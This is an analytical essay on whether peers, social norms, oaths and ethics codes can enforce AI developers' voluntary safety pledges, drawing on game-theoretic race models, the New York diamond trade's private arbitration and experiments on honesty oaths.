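# Whether peers and social norms enforce the voluntary safety pledges of AI developers

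## What have AI developers promised, and what would count as enforcement?

A voluntary pledge is a public promise that no law required. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have promised governments, customers and their own staff that they will test new models for dangerous abilities, protect the models from theft, publish the test results and keep the technology out of certain uses. Some have also made a pause pledge, a promise to stop training or releasing models if the required safeguards are not ready. The best-known pledges come from frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

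Such pledges often stand in for laws that do not exist yet. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, the forecaster Wildeford describes a common path from pledge to law: a company adopts its own policy, governments gather companies around broader goals, the practices that work become industry custom, and legislators write the custom into law. Airlines followed a similar path before formal aviation regulation, but Wildeford doubts that AI will leave as much time for it. Until such laws exist, much depends on what happens to a company that breaks its pledge.

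### Four kinds of pledge

In a joint pledge to governments, several companies accept the same text. Under the White House's 2023 *Voluntary AI Commitments*, for example, companies agreed to red-team their major new models, which means having testers attack them to find out what harm they can do. Companies accepted further joint texts in Seoul in 2024 and in Washington in September 2026 (the White House Accord on Super Intelligence).

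A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. For example, a framework might rule out releasing a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon until stronger safeguards are in place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an early example, and Wildeford also lists frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 as of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. A company can amend its own framework at any time without anyone else's agreement.

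Other promises concern a single thing, such as a resource for one team or a use of AI that the company rules out. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. In 2018, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons.

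Individuals can sign pledges too. An engineer might sign a statement that she will never work on autonomous weapons. Her employer cannot amend that promise, and it still applies when she changes jobs.

Much of what companies publish about safety is not a pledge. AI Lab Watch, a project that tracks developers' commitments, wants companies to distinguish explanations of their plans from binding commitments. This is fair because a company that changes a plan has not broken a promise. The project also recommends conditional commitments for steps that would seriously hurt a company and achieve little if it took them alone. The company promises to act once it has assurance that every other frontier developer will do the same. By contrast, an escape clause lets a company relax a pledge under stated conditions, such as a rival pulling ahead without equal safeguards. A company that invokes one can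 drop the safeguard without technically breaking its promise.

### What enforcement is, and what only looks like it

Enforcement means that somebody penalizes a developer for breaking a promise, and that the penalty is large and likely enough to affect the developer's choice. A company that skips a safety test and then loses customers to a cheaper rival has not been penalized for the breach. A week of angry commentary is a penalty for the breach, but an executive who expects nothing worse may well go ahead anyway. A credible threat can also deter breaches for years without anyone having to carry it out.

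Developers can make a pledge voluntarily and still be punished for breaking it. *Voluntary safety commitments*, a game-theoretic study of companies racing for supremacy in AI, starts from the finding that sanctioning all risky conduct, regardless of what anyone promised, can produce socially unwanted outcomes. It proposes instead that developers choose whether to bind themselves to safe conduct, and that their peers or a government punish those who break the agreement. This arrangement is closer to regulation than to soft law, the usual name for rules without legal force.

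Companies also keep some promises without any enforcement, because doing so serves their own interests. A developer that guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) protects its most valuable trade secret, and it would presumably hire the security staff even if it had made no promise to a government. *A Theory of Customary International Law*, a study of the unwritten rules that states appear to obey, found the same pattern in neutrality, diplomatic immunity, the capture of ships in wartime and jurisdiction at sea. Most of the supposed rules in these areas reflected only that states' interests happened to coincide.

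Other promises require no action from developers, at least for now. For example, a company might promise to withhold any model that passes a certain danger threshold. While its models stay well below the threshold, the company has nothing to withhold, so a perfect record over those years doesn't show what it will do when a model crosses the threshold.

A company can also rewrite a promise before it binds. If the company is close to a threshold, it can raise the threshold and remain in compliance with a pledge that no longer constrains it. In a July 2026 report from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier pause commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Critics may condemn the rewriting itself.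 If their criticism deters companies, they are enforcing a broader norm against weakening pledges, but this enforcement would not show up in a count of broken promises.

### Who could impose the cost

Three things could enforce a developer's pledge: law, internal sanctions (penalties imposed through an organisation's own powers, such as dismissal or a board veto), and condemnation by peers and the public. *When Civil Society Uses an Iron Fist*, by the law professor Ellickson, uses a longer list of things that restrain people: conscience, retaliation by the victim, diffuse social pressure, the rules of organisations and the law of governments.

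Ellickson's main example comes from the 2014 football World Cup, where the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez bit the Italian defender Giorgio Chiellini on the shoulder. Brazilian prosecutors did not charge Suárez, and Chiellini did not sue. Ellickson found no evidence that opponents retaliated on the pitch over the next two years. FIFA, the association that runs the World Cup, banned Suárez from football under its supervision for four months and from nine matches with his national team, and fined him 100,000 Swiss francs. Several enforcers could have punished Suárez, and football fans broadly agreed on which one should.

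It is harder to identify who or what could enforce AI pledges. A company has no conscience, though its executives do, and the people a reckless release would endanger are too scattered to retaliate. There is also no obvious counterpart to FIFA. The Accord of 2026 brought the largest American developers together but has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

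For example, a developer's framework might promise an outside laboratory two months to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons. If a rival announces a launch and the developer's chief executive then releases her company's model after two weeks, with the tests unfinished, the developer has broken its promise.

If no statute required the tests, a prosecutor could not charge the company for skipping them. A consumer regulator could still argue that the company deceived its customers if it had advertised the testing. Baker Botts reports that the US Federal Trade Commission is already examining several AI companies for potentially unfair or deceptive practices. Wildeford describes another route, available only after the model has helped someone cause harm. The victims' lawyers could then point to the tests that other developers run, because courts often judge negligence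 by what is customary in an industry.

Sanctions from inside the company could come faster. The board could order the model withdrawn, cut the chief executive's pay or dismiss her. The signatories of the Accord have agreed to a step in this direction. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives 31 January 2027 as the target date for independent board committees to meet and review compliance. Internal sanctions are weak, however, because the person who broke the promise may control them.

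Peers and the public have no formal powers over the company, but its engineers could protest or resign, outside scientists could refuse to work with it, rival firms could criticise it in public and customers could leave. Such a penalty is a peer sanction when it comes from equals, meaning colleagues, fellow professionals or rival firms. Whether people reliably impose these penalties depends on a social norm, a rule that people follow partly because they expect others to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out an influential version of this idea from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in which people prefer to conform provided they believe that others conform and that others think one ought to. Brushing one's teeth in the morning is not a social norm in this sense, because people do it whether or not their neighbours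 do.

This makes norms more fragile than private convictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a study in which every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, yet they guessed that only half of other landlords would be. Executives could make the same mistake. If each came to believe that nobody else still completes external tests, the norm could collapse even though all of them privately thought the tests should be done.

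### Four conditions

Enforcement requires four things, no matter who does it. The promise has to be specific enough for people to agree on what would break it. Someone other than the developer that breaks it has to be able to see the breach, and has to be willing to punish it. The punishment also has to outweigh what the developer gains from breaking the promise.

OpenAI's promise of computing power included a percentage but was still ambiguous. In one passage of the announcement, the 20% was for the effort that the new team would lead. Elsewhere, OpenAI spread it over four years and said it was for solving superintelligence alignment, a problem to which the company expected many teams to contribute. Critics therefore could not say how much the team should have received in its first year, or whether work done elsewhere in the company counted. A breach was also hard to see, because companies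 do not normally disclose how they divide computing power among their teams. About ten months after the announcement, Fortune (2024) reported that the team had never received the promised share, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team's work.

People may also be unwilling to punish a company that breaks its pledge. An employee who protests risks her job, and a scientist who boycotts a company loses access to its models, so each has a reason to leave the punishment to others. Economists call this second-order free riding. Sometimes few people even check for violations. *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that people paid almost no attention to what the frameworks said or whether companies were following them.

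A reader of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's newsletter thinks such scepticism goes too far. Drawing on experience of voluntary commitments in other industries, the reader argued that a company that abandons one risks looking hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own staff, facing claims of deceptive advertising, and being sued by shareholders if it misled them. It would also have to undo the teams and procedures it built around the pledge. That difficulty may well help to keep a pledge in place, but nobody imposes it as a penalty, so it is inertia rather than enforcement. The other risks depend on somebody bringing a claim or acting on their distrust of the company.

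A rough sum shows how quickly weak conditions add up. Let *G* be the company's gain from the breach and *S* the cost of the punishment. Let *p* be the chance that others find out, *q* the chance that they then agree the conduct broke the promise, and *r* the chance that somebody then punishes it. For a company that weighs only expected gains and losses, the threat deters when

*p* × *q* × *r* × *S* > *G*.

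If each chance is one half, the punishment must be more than eight times the gain. The gain is likely to be largest in a close race, when an early launch is worth the most.

In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) analyzed a similar problem for treaties. In their example, two states with tariffs of 100% agree to cut them, and either can respond to cheating by suspending the agreement. A suspension of two periods is enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. Deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefit, so they require longer suspensions. Even permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general lesson that more demanding promises need stronger punishment carries over to AI pledges. AI developers may be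 worse placed than these states, because a retaliatory tariff hurts the state that cheated, whereas a company that drops its safety tests in response to a rival doing so does the rival no obvious harm.

### Why a kept promise is weak evidence

Downs and colleagues were answering scholars who had noticed that states mostly comply with treaties despite little enforcement, and who concluded that enforcement hardly matters. In reply, they tell a story about a school board member who favours cutting music budgets. She attends fifteen school orchestra concerts in her own district, where rehearsals have fallen by 75%, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and decides that rehearsals are useless, without considering that her own district's orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

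Companies choose their own pledges, so a developer that keeps nine out of ten may have made nine easy ones. Judging its record requires knowing how far each pledge moved the company from what it would have done anyway. Pledges kept after they became expensive are better evidence, as when a company delays a release even though a rival has launched and the delay is costing it revenue. Even then, the reason might be a lawyer's advice, a board's veto or the executives' own convictions. The case for a social norm is stronger if the people who made the decision feared the reaction of colleagues or rivals, or if the company behaved differently when it thought nobody was watching.

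Broken promises are also ambiguous evidence of whether a norm has force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a report that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik hunted alone so that they would not have to share their prey. An observer would have seen little sharing, but the norm was strong enough that people went out of their way to avoid having to follow it. A developer that conceals an unfinished safety test, or amends its framework the week before a release, may likewise be trying to avoid condemnation. That would suggest the norm has some force, though not enough to make the developer keep its original promise.

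## How could peers enforce a promise that no court will?

Peers can seldom impose a single penalty that outweighs what a company gains by breaking an expensive promise. But if they expect to deal with the company for years, they can impose a smaller penalty repeatedly. Game theorists study such situations as repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can respond to one another's earlier actions.

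### Repeated dealings

Suppose a developer would gain *b*, once, from breaking its promise. Others find out with probability *p*. If they do, they trust the developer less from then on, which costs it *c* in every later period. For example, good researchers might turn down its job offers, or governments might demand proof of claims that they used to accept. The developer also cares less about costs that are further away. It multiplies the next period's cost by a discount factor *d*, which lies between 0 and 1, the following period's by *d*², and so on. Once others know about the breach, the total cost is

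*c* × (*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …).

The sum in brackets works out at *d*/(1 − *d*). To see why, call the sum *X*. Each term is *d* times the one before, so *X* = *d* + *dX*, and solving for *X* gives *d*/(1 − *d*). The developer pays only if others find out, so it keeps the promise when

*b* ≤ *p* × *c* × *d*/(1 − *d*).

In the table below, the breach is worth 10 and each period of distrust costs 2.

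| Chance of detection (*p*) | Discount factor (*d*) | Expected cost of the breach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 18 | Promise kept |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 9 | Promise broken |
| 1 | 0.8 | 8 | Promise broken |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4 | Promise broken |

A penalty of 2 is enough to deter a patient developer from breaking its pledge, even for a gain of 10, if the developer cannot hide what it does.

The second row describes a developer that is hard to observe, such as one that tests its models in private and publishes only a summary. Its peers are just as willing to punish it and the punishment is just as severe, but they catch only half of its breaches. With these figures, the promise holds only if they catch at least about 56%.

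In the third row, everyone can see the breach but the developer expects a short race. The discount factor covers both impatience and the chance that there will be no next period. If a developer thinks there is a 10% chance each period that the race will end and its reputation will stop mattering, it expects nine more periods on average. At 20% it expects only four, which is too few for its peers to take back a gain of 10 at a rate of 2 per period. A developer might expect a short race because it believes that the first company to build a far more capable system will be beyond the reach of its critics, or because it is running out of money.

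A developer that is both hard to observe and in a short race faces an expected total penalty of only 4. Its peers would have to raise the penalty from 2 to 5 per period to deter it.

A known end date causes another problem when the punishment is withdrawing cooperation. Nobody can retaliate after the last period, so players have no reason to cooperate in it. Since they won't cooperate then anyway, threatening to stop cooperating can't deter them from defecting in the period before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Players who don't know when the game will end can still threaten each other credibly.

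### The cost of punishing others

The inequality treats the cost *c* as given. In practice, other people have to impose it at some loss to themselves, which tempts them into second-order free riding.

Suppose that ten laboratories would each gain 3 if one of them punished a rival's breach, because the punishment would make another breach less likely. The laboratory that punished the rival would also lose 5. Together the ten would gain 30 and lose only 5, but the punisher would gain 3 and lose 5, so each laboratory does better by staying silent. If all ten reason this way, nobody punishes the rival, even if all ten keep their own promises. They differ from ordinary free riders, who break the rule and leave others to bear the burden of keeping it.

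The political scientist Robert Axelrod (1986) explored one answer in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*, using a computer simulation of players with limited rationality. Strategies became more common when they did relatively well, not because players worked out which was best. Players could break a norm, and others could punish them, though punishing lowered the punisher's own score. Axelrod added a metanorm, a norm of punishing people who see a breach and let it pass. When players punished at both levels, the original norm could take hold.

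In the example of the ten laboratories, a laboratory that expects nobody else to act loses 2 by punishing the rival. If its peers would penalize it by more than 2 for staying silent, it does better to punish. If it expects another laboratory to punish the rival, the penalty for silence has to exceed 5, because it would get the benefit without acting. Among AI developers, a metanorm might mean that scientists criticize a company for skipping its safety tests and also criticize the business partners and research groups that keep working with it as before.

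Punishing people who stay silent about a breach also burdens the punisher, so people may leave that to others as well. A third level of punishment would have the same problem. The regress would stop if the indignation that makes people punish breaches also made them punish silence, but this is an assumption about psychology that a simulation cannot confirm.

The simulation's results are also fragile. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances can be deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and could get the opposite results by running it longer, slightly changing some parameters or changing some of its arbitrary assumptions. Metanorms remain a plausible mechanism, but Axelrod's runs are poor evidence that a norm backed by metanorms will last.

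People may also punish others even when they don't benefit from doing so. Economists test this with public-goods experiments, in which each member of a group receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and shares it equally among everyone, including those who put nothing in. For example, if four people play and the experimenter doubles the pot, each coin contributed returns half a coin to each player. The group gains a coin overall, but the contributor loses half a coin.

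Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people punished free riders heavily, even though doing so was costly and brought them no material benefit. The further a free rider fell below the group's standard, the more they punished him. A player who cared only about money would not punish anyone under these conditions, and without the threat of punishment he would contribute nothing. If he expects others to punish him, he has a reason to contribute.

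This gives some support to the idea that norms can enforce promises, because it suggests that some people will pay to punish free riders without a metanorm to push them. But the comparison with AI companies is loose. A player in such an experiment has lost money because of the free rider and can respond at once by giving up a little more. An engineer who learns that her employer cut a test short may have lost nothing herself, and she could lose her career by protesting.

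Punishment can also work against cooperation. In later experiments, some groups punished cooperators as well as free riders. An AI company that delays a launch or publishes unflattering test results makes its rivals look careless, and they might similarly punish it by ridiculing its caution. Whether punishment supports a safety norm therefore depends on what the punishers want.

### How diamond dealers enforced their bargains

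Second-order free riding is less of a problem when punishing is in the punisher's own interest. A merchant who refuses to sell on credit to a known defaulter is protecting his own money, even if the refusal also helps the rest of the trade. Bernstein (1992), in *Opting Out of the Legal System*, studied New York's diamond industry, which relied on this kind of refusal. Dealers often sold stones on thirty or sixty days' credit and sealed the bargain with a handshake and the Yiddish phrase "mazel and broche".

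Courts could have enforced written contracts, but a judgment could take up to three years, and judges were reluctant to award the profits a dealer might have made if his buyer had paid on time. A lawsuit would also have exposed business that dealers preferred to keep secret. Dealers relied instead on what Bernstein calls a reputation bond, which is worth the present value of the profits a dealer would lose on future deals if he broke a contract, minus whatever he could recoup elsewhere. This corresponds to the right-hand side of the inequality when others are certain to find out about the breach.

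The New York Diamond Dealers Club made the loss of reputation quicker and more certain. Every member signed an agreement to take disputes with other members to the club's arbitrators, and the club could fine or expel a member who went to court without its permission. Members brought around 150 disputes a year and settled about 85% of them in compulsory conciliation. In the rest, the arbitrators could order punitive damages or a donation to charity. When one dealer mislaid a stone and falsely accused another of stealing it, they ordered the accuser to apologize publicly and give $50,000 to a Jewish charity.

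The club kept a judgment secret if the loser paid within ten working days. Otherwise, it posted the decision and his picture in its rooms and informed the other exchanges in the World Federation of Diamond Bourses. The federation had twenty member exchanges, and each had agreed to enforce the others' judgments. A dealer who refused to pay one seller in New York could therefore be unable to trade in several countries.

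This system needed a group small and close enough for members to know one another, directly or through someone else. The club had 2,000 members, but Orthodox Jews had long dominated the trade, and they shared a body of commercial law as well as a religious and social life. Rabbinical courts could exclude a defaulter from the Jewish community. Newcomers needed two years in the industry, and the club displayed their pictures for ten days so that members could object. Membership also tended to run in families, which would have given dealers a reason to care about their reputations beyond their own careers. The value of *d* in the inequality was therefore high.

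Members also spread news of bad conduct quickly through gossip on the trading floor, but they used other safeguards where reputation was too weak. Some cheating was hard to detect. For example, if a buyer offered $500 a carat through a broker, the broker could tell the seller the offer was $400 and keep the difference. To prevent this, the buyer sealed the stone in an envelope, wrote his terms on it and signed across the seal. Dealers also usually sold the largest stones at public auction, partly because a dealer might have gained more by breaking such a bargain than his good name was worth.

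Finally, membership was valuable. Club members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States, and in most years there was a waiting list to join. Reputation seems to have mattered more than the arbitrators did. Dealers told Bernstein that they offered the same terms to non-members, who had no automatic right to arbitration, and that they chose trading partners purely by reputation. These self-reports are weaker evidence than a comparison of actual prices would be, but they fit Bernstein's observation that members rarely asked a court to confirm an arbitration judgment.

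Even this club had trouble using expulsion, its most severe penalty. An expelled member has little to lose by suing, and the arbitrators suspended members more often than they expelled them. In the early 1980s, the club expelled the dealer Martin Rapaport for disparaging the trade's ethics in the press. According to Bernstein, the real reason was his published price list, which other dealers opposed. Rapaport went to court, the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation that it later dropped, and the club eventually took him back and made him an arbitrator. Bernstein's explanation is that Rapaport had not cheated anyone, so other traders had no commercial reason to avoid him. The episode made the club wary of expelling members, and it began to get a court order first.

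The Rapaport case suggests that if AI developers policed themselves through a similar club, members might use their powers against a company whose openness embarrasses them rather than one that breaks its safety promises. Such systems can also decay. Richman (2017), in *An Autopsy of Cooperation*, reported that trust among diamond merchants had eroded in recent years, along with their confidence in the industry's arbitration.

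Frontier developers meet only some of the conditions that helped the dealers. There are few of them, and they compete for many of the same researchers and customers, so news of a breach could travel fast once it got out. But much of their safety work happens in private, and they don't review one another's work as routinely as nuclear operators review one another's plants. They also have no club that could put a company out of business by expelling it. A seller who isn't paid knows it immediately and has good reason to complain, but people endangered by a skipped safety test may never hear about it.

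### A model of the AI race

The diamond trade could go on indefinitely, but AI developers may believe they are racing for a prize that only the first to finish will win. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models such a race to see whether voluntary pledges could make it safer.

In the basic model, two developers choose in each round whether to take safety precautions, which cost money and slow them down. In the main simulations, a safe developer pays 1 per round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5. The two share a market income of 4 per round in proportion to their speeds. The first to complete about 100 steps of development wins a prize of 10,000, which they split if they finish together. But an unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has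 gained.

The outcome depends on how likely the disaster is. Suppose the risk is 60% for a developer that never takes precautions. Putting the figures above into the payoff formulas of Han and colleagues gives these averages per round:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Developer is unsafe | 61 | 31 |

Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, but when both are unsafe each gets a payoff of 31, instead of the 51 each would get if both were safe. The developers face this dilemma when the risk of disaster is roughly between 33% and 78%. Above that range, players who imitate successful ones come to choose safety without enforcement. Below it, both developers earn more by racing, and Han and colleagues regard this as the better outcome for the group.

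This is why punishing everyone who skips precautions can backfire in the model. If the sanction is easy to impose and severe, it also stops developers from taking low risks that would have benefited both of them. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only dangerous races, but it would need to know the risk in advance, which it usually doesn't with a new technology.

Han and colleagues therefore added a stage before the race in which developers can promise each other to be safe. The promise binds only if both agree to it. A developer that refuses can take risks without punishment, while one that agrees and then cheats loses speed. The punishment can come from its rival, who also gives up some speed to impose it, or from an outside institution such as the European Union or the United Nations. With peer punishment, there are five types of developer:

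- One makes the promise, keeps it and punishes a partner who cheats.
- Another makes and keeps the promise but never punishes anyone, which makes it a second-order free rider.
- A third promises safety and then cheats.
- A fourth refuses to promise and openly takes risks.
- The last refuses to promise but is always safe anyway.

The simulation follows a population of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well and occasionally try something else at random. When the risk is low, open risk-takers dominate. In the lower part of the dilemma range, players who keep their promise and punish cheats are the most common. At higher risks, players who act safely without promising dominate. The voluntary system allows more risk-taking than punishing all unsafe conduct does when the risk is low, and generally less within the dilemma range. Results are similar when an institution does the punishing,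 although a penalty half as large is less effective in the dilemma range.

The promise works partly because it is conditional. A developer that keeps its promises acts safely only if its partner has also promised, and otherwise it races, so a company that refuses to commit cannot exploit a cautious rival. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which promise-keeping developers act safely regardless of any agreement, and found similar overall safety.

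The result depends heavily on how much the punishment slows its target. In the main simulations, the full penalty removed 1 of an unsafe developer's 1.5 units of speed. When punishers had to give up as much speed as they took from the cheat, cheating could persist. It is not clear how a real company could slow a rival this much. It might refuse to share research or persuade others to withhold computing power, but competition law limits what rivals may agree to do.

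Ordinary disapproval would be far too weak to deter cheating in this model. Two safe developers each receive 5,000 as their half of the prize but earn only 200 each in market income over a full race, so even a complete customer boycott would cost a developer only 200. Han and colleagues suggest that punishment could damage a cheat's public reputation, but this would deter cheating only if the damage reduced the cheat's chance of winning or the value of the prize.

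The model also leaves out several difficulties that real promises face. It assumes that developers agree on what counts as safe and that a cheat cannot hide what it did from its partner, so *p* is in effect 1. The simulations involve only two developers, and the paper leaves agreements among larger groups for future work. Earlier research on the basic race found broadly the same pattern with more competitors, except that the range in which safety wins unaided disappeared as their number grew. Han and colleagues also assume that some institution exists to organize the sanctions, and they suggest that companies could secure their agreements with legal contracts, which would again rely on courts for enforcement.

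Finally, a disaster in the model destroys the gains of the developer that took the risk but does not harm the public. If the risk is 10%, two unsafe developers average about 69 per round, compared with 51 for two safe ones, so the race counts as socially beneficial in the model. If a disaster could also injure people outside the two companies, the extra 18 per round might be far too small to compensate for the harm, and letting developers opt out of the promise would be much harder to defend.

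## Do oaths and codes of ethics change what people do?

Peers can punish only the breaches they discover, but a person knows when she has broken her own word. Oaths, which are solemn personal promises, and codes of ethics, which are a profession's written standards for its members, both appeal to conscience. If either makes engineers and executives much more honest, it could protect safety promises that outsiders can't check.

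### Reading a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and says the code should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code affects decisions, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text. Everyone then said what they would do in 11 situations, most of which the researchers had adapted from questions programmers had posted online.

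The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the situations, so chance could easily explain the gaps between the two groups. One situation resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software reduced a diesel car's emissions only when it detected an inspection. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 were willing to write such software, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not.

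But the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a gap of less than roughly 20 percentage points would usually not be statistically significant. The comparison group had also read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only the code's additional effect. And participants were only describing what they would do, without having to give anything up. McNamara and colleagues report that several earlier studies in other fields found fewer unethical choices when people had a code, though others found no effect. Murphy-Hill told NC State (2018), his university's news service, that keeping the code up to date was still admirable, but that the profession now had to find out what does promote ethical behavior.

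Knowing about the Volkswagen scandal may have made students less willing to write test-evading software. When the researchers asked about news stories afterwards, nineteen students mentioned the scandal, and none of them was willing to write the software. Students who didn't mention it were significantly more willing. But the researchers did not decide at random who knew about the scandal, and students who follow such news may already care more about ethics. Those who knew about it may also have feared the consequences, since the scandal had cost Volkswagen about $30 billion by then.

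### Swearing to be honest

People who take an oath have to commit to something, not just read it. *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024), the largest experiment on oaths, compared 21 honesty oaths in a sample of 21,506 people in the United Kingdom and the United States.

Participants earned money by sorting numbers into odd and even against the clock, and made 49 pence on average. They then reported their income and paid 35% of the reported amount in tax, which went to the Red Cross. Someone who had earned £1 kept 65 pence by reporting all of it and the full £1 by reporting nothing, with no penalty for lying. Before reporting, most participants were asked to tick a box next to an oath or retype it, though they could skip it. About 950 people saw no oath.

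People who saw an oath reported 86.2% of their income on average, compared with 82.3% for those who saw none. That difference of 3.9 percentage points is an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.09, or about a tenth of the normal variation between people. Ten of the 21 oaths had a statistically significant effect.

The most effective oath was a dry statement that the participant would provide "honest information when reporting my final income from the sorting task". It raised the share of income reported by an estimated 8.5 points, or 7.4 after correcting for the luck involved in ranking first among 21 oaths. The proportion of people who underreported fell from 31.3% to 18.5%. An oath stating that misreporting was forbidden did nearly as well. Swearing "upon my honor" did no better than a plain declaration of honesty, and an oath about earning the trust of fellow citizens had almost no effect. None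 of the elaborate oaths beat the plain declaration by a statistically significant margin after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, so the evidence that specific wording helps is only suggestive.

Other experiments also find small effects. An earlier review of 124 results found an average effect size (*d*) of 0.27, but Zickfeld and colleagues note that this could fall to 0.14 once corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty*, which covers a series of experiments in several countries, reports a *d* of 0.13. In one of those experiments, the oath made people less honest.

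### Calling a lie a lie

People can believe they have kept an oath to tell the truth if they don't think of what they did as lying. *Truth Telling Under Oath* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a two-player game. The sender saw a die roll and told the receiver what it was, truthfully or not. The receiver then picked a number, and the payments depended on whether it matched the roll. In one round, misleading the receiver raised the sender's payment from 20 to 21 and cut the receiver's from 20 to 15. In another, it raised both payments from 20 to 30.

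Before entering the laboratory, half of the 240 senders were free to sign an oath to tell the truth throughout the experiment. They did not yet know what the experiment was about, and 115 of the 120 signed. Half of the senders also received instructions that described a false message as a lie, while the instructions for the other half used neutral words. Each sender played four rounds, with these results:

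| Instructions | Lies without the oath | Lies with the oath |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording | 34.2% | 30.4% |
| False messages called lies | 25.4% | 17.1% |

When the instructions used neutral wording, the difference the oath made could easily have been due to chance. When they labelled lies as lies, the oath cut lying by a third, and the number of senders who told the truth in all four rounds rose from 14 to 32 out of 60.

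Senders with the neutral instructions seem to have noticed that they were lying. When they lied under oath, they typically took 37 seconds to decide, compared with 31 seconds without an oath. Jacquemet and colleagues think that they saw the conflict and concluded that the game allowed it. Companies offer similar excuses. An engineer who has sworn to be honest may find it easier to approve a "revised testing schedule" than to approve breaking a promise to test, even if they are the same thing.

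Many people also lie under oath when the lie helps the person they are dealing with. In the game with explicit wording, the oath cut selfish lies from 35.0% to 16.7%, but senders still lied 36.7% of the time when the lie benefited both players. *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?* reports a similar pattern among future managers. Dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41%, though the statistical evidence for this overall drop was weak. The oath had much more effect on lies at the receiver's expense than on mutually beneficial ones. An employee's lie to hide an unfinished safety test has elements of both kinds, because it helps her colleagues but puts strangers at risk.

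It is less clear whether oaths change the behavior of the most dishonest people. *Who'll stop lying under oath?* (Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues, 2020) found in tax games that an oath reduced the number of people who lied some of the time but not the number of chronic liars. In the experiment by Zickfeld and colleagues, however, the most effective oath cut the proportion of people who reported no income from 9.4% to 4.8%.

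### Two results that collapsed

Earlier claims about oaths and moral reminders were much bolder. In 2008, Mazar, Amir and Ariely reported that people stopped cheating after trying to recall the Ten Commandments. They gave 229 people, including students, a sheet of number puzzles and let some of them take it away, so nobody could check how many they had solved. Two randomly chosen participants would receive $10 for every puzzle they claimed to have solved. People who had recalled ten books from high school claimed 4.22 puzzles on average, while those who had recalled the Commandments claimed 2.77, about as many as people who had no chance to cheat. The effect size (*d*) was 0.48, five times the average in the comparison of honesty oaths.

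Other researchers cited the article more than 1,600 times, and the experiment featured in policy recommendations to President Obama. In *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment in 25 laboratories, with materials that Mazar, Amir and Ariely supplied and a plan they approved. In the main analysis, which used 4,674 people from 19 laboratories, those who had recalled the Commandments claimed on average 0.11 more puzzles than those who had recalled books. The margin of error ran from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more, which rules out anything close to the original drop of 1.45.

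Another well-known study reported that people fill in forms more honestly if they sign a declaration at the top, before they start, instead of at the bottom. It has since been retracted, so it is not evidence for moving the signature. The comparison by Zickfeld and colleagues does not support the claim either, because every oath in it came before the participants reported their income. Swearing immediately before reporting worked slightly better than swearing before the sorting task, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

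These failures don't show why some oaths work. Zickfeld and colleagues did not compare swearing an oath with reading the same words. The failed replication and the ACM experiment suggest that a reminder alone does little, but neither tested a reminder as specific as the most effective oath.

### Adding a penalty

None of these oaths came with a punishment for breaking it. Zickfeld and colleagues considered versions that added outside factors such as punishment, but dropped them because they did not fit the study's design. Their results therefore measure only a promise's effect through conscience.

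Bankers who break the Dutch banker's oath can be punished under disciplinary law. In the rough sum for deterrence, that law supplies the punishment, *S*, and raises *r* by giving someone the job of imposing it. The oath can raise *q* by telling bankers and those who judge them what counts as misconduct, but neither the oath nor the law makes hidden misconduct much easier to find.

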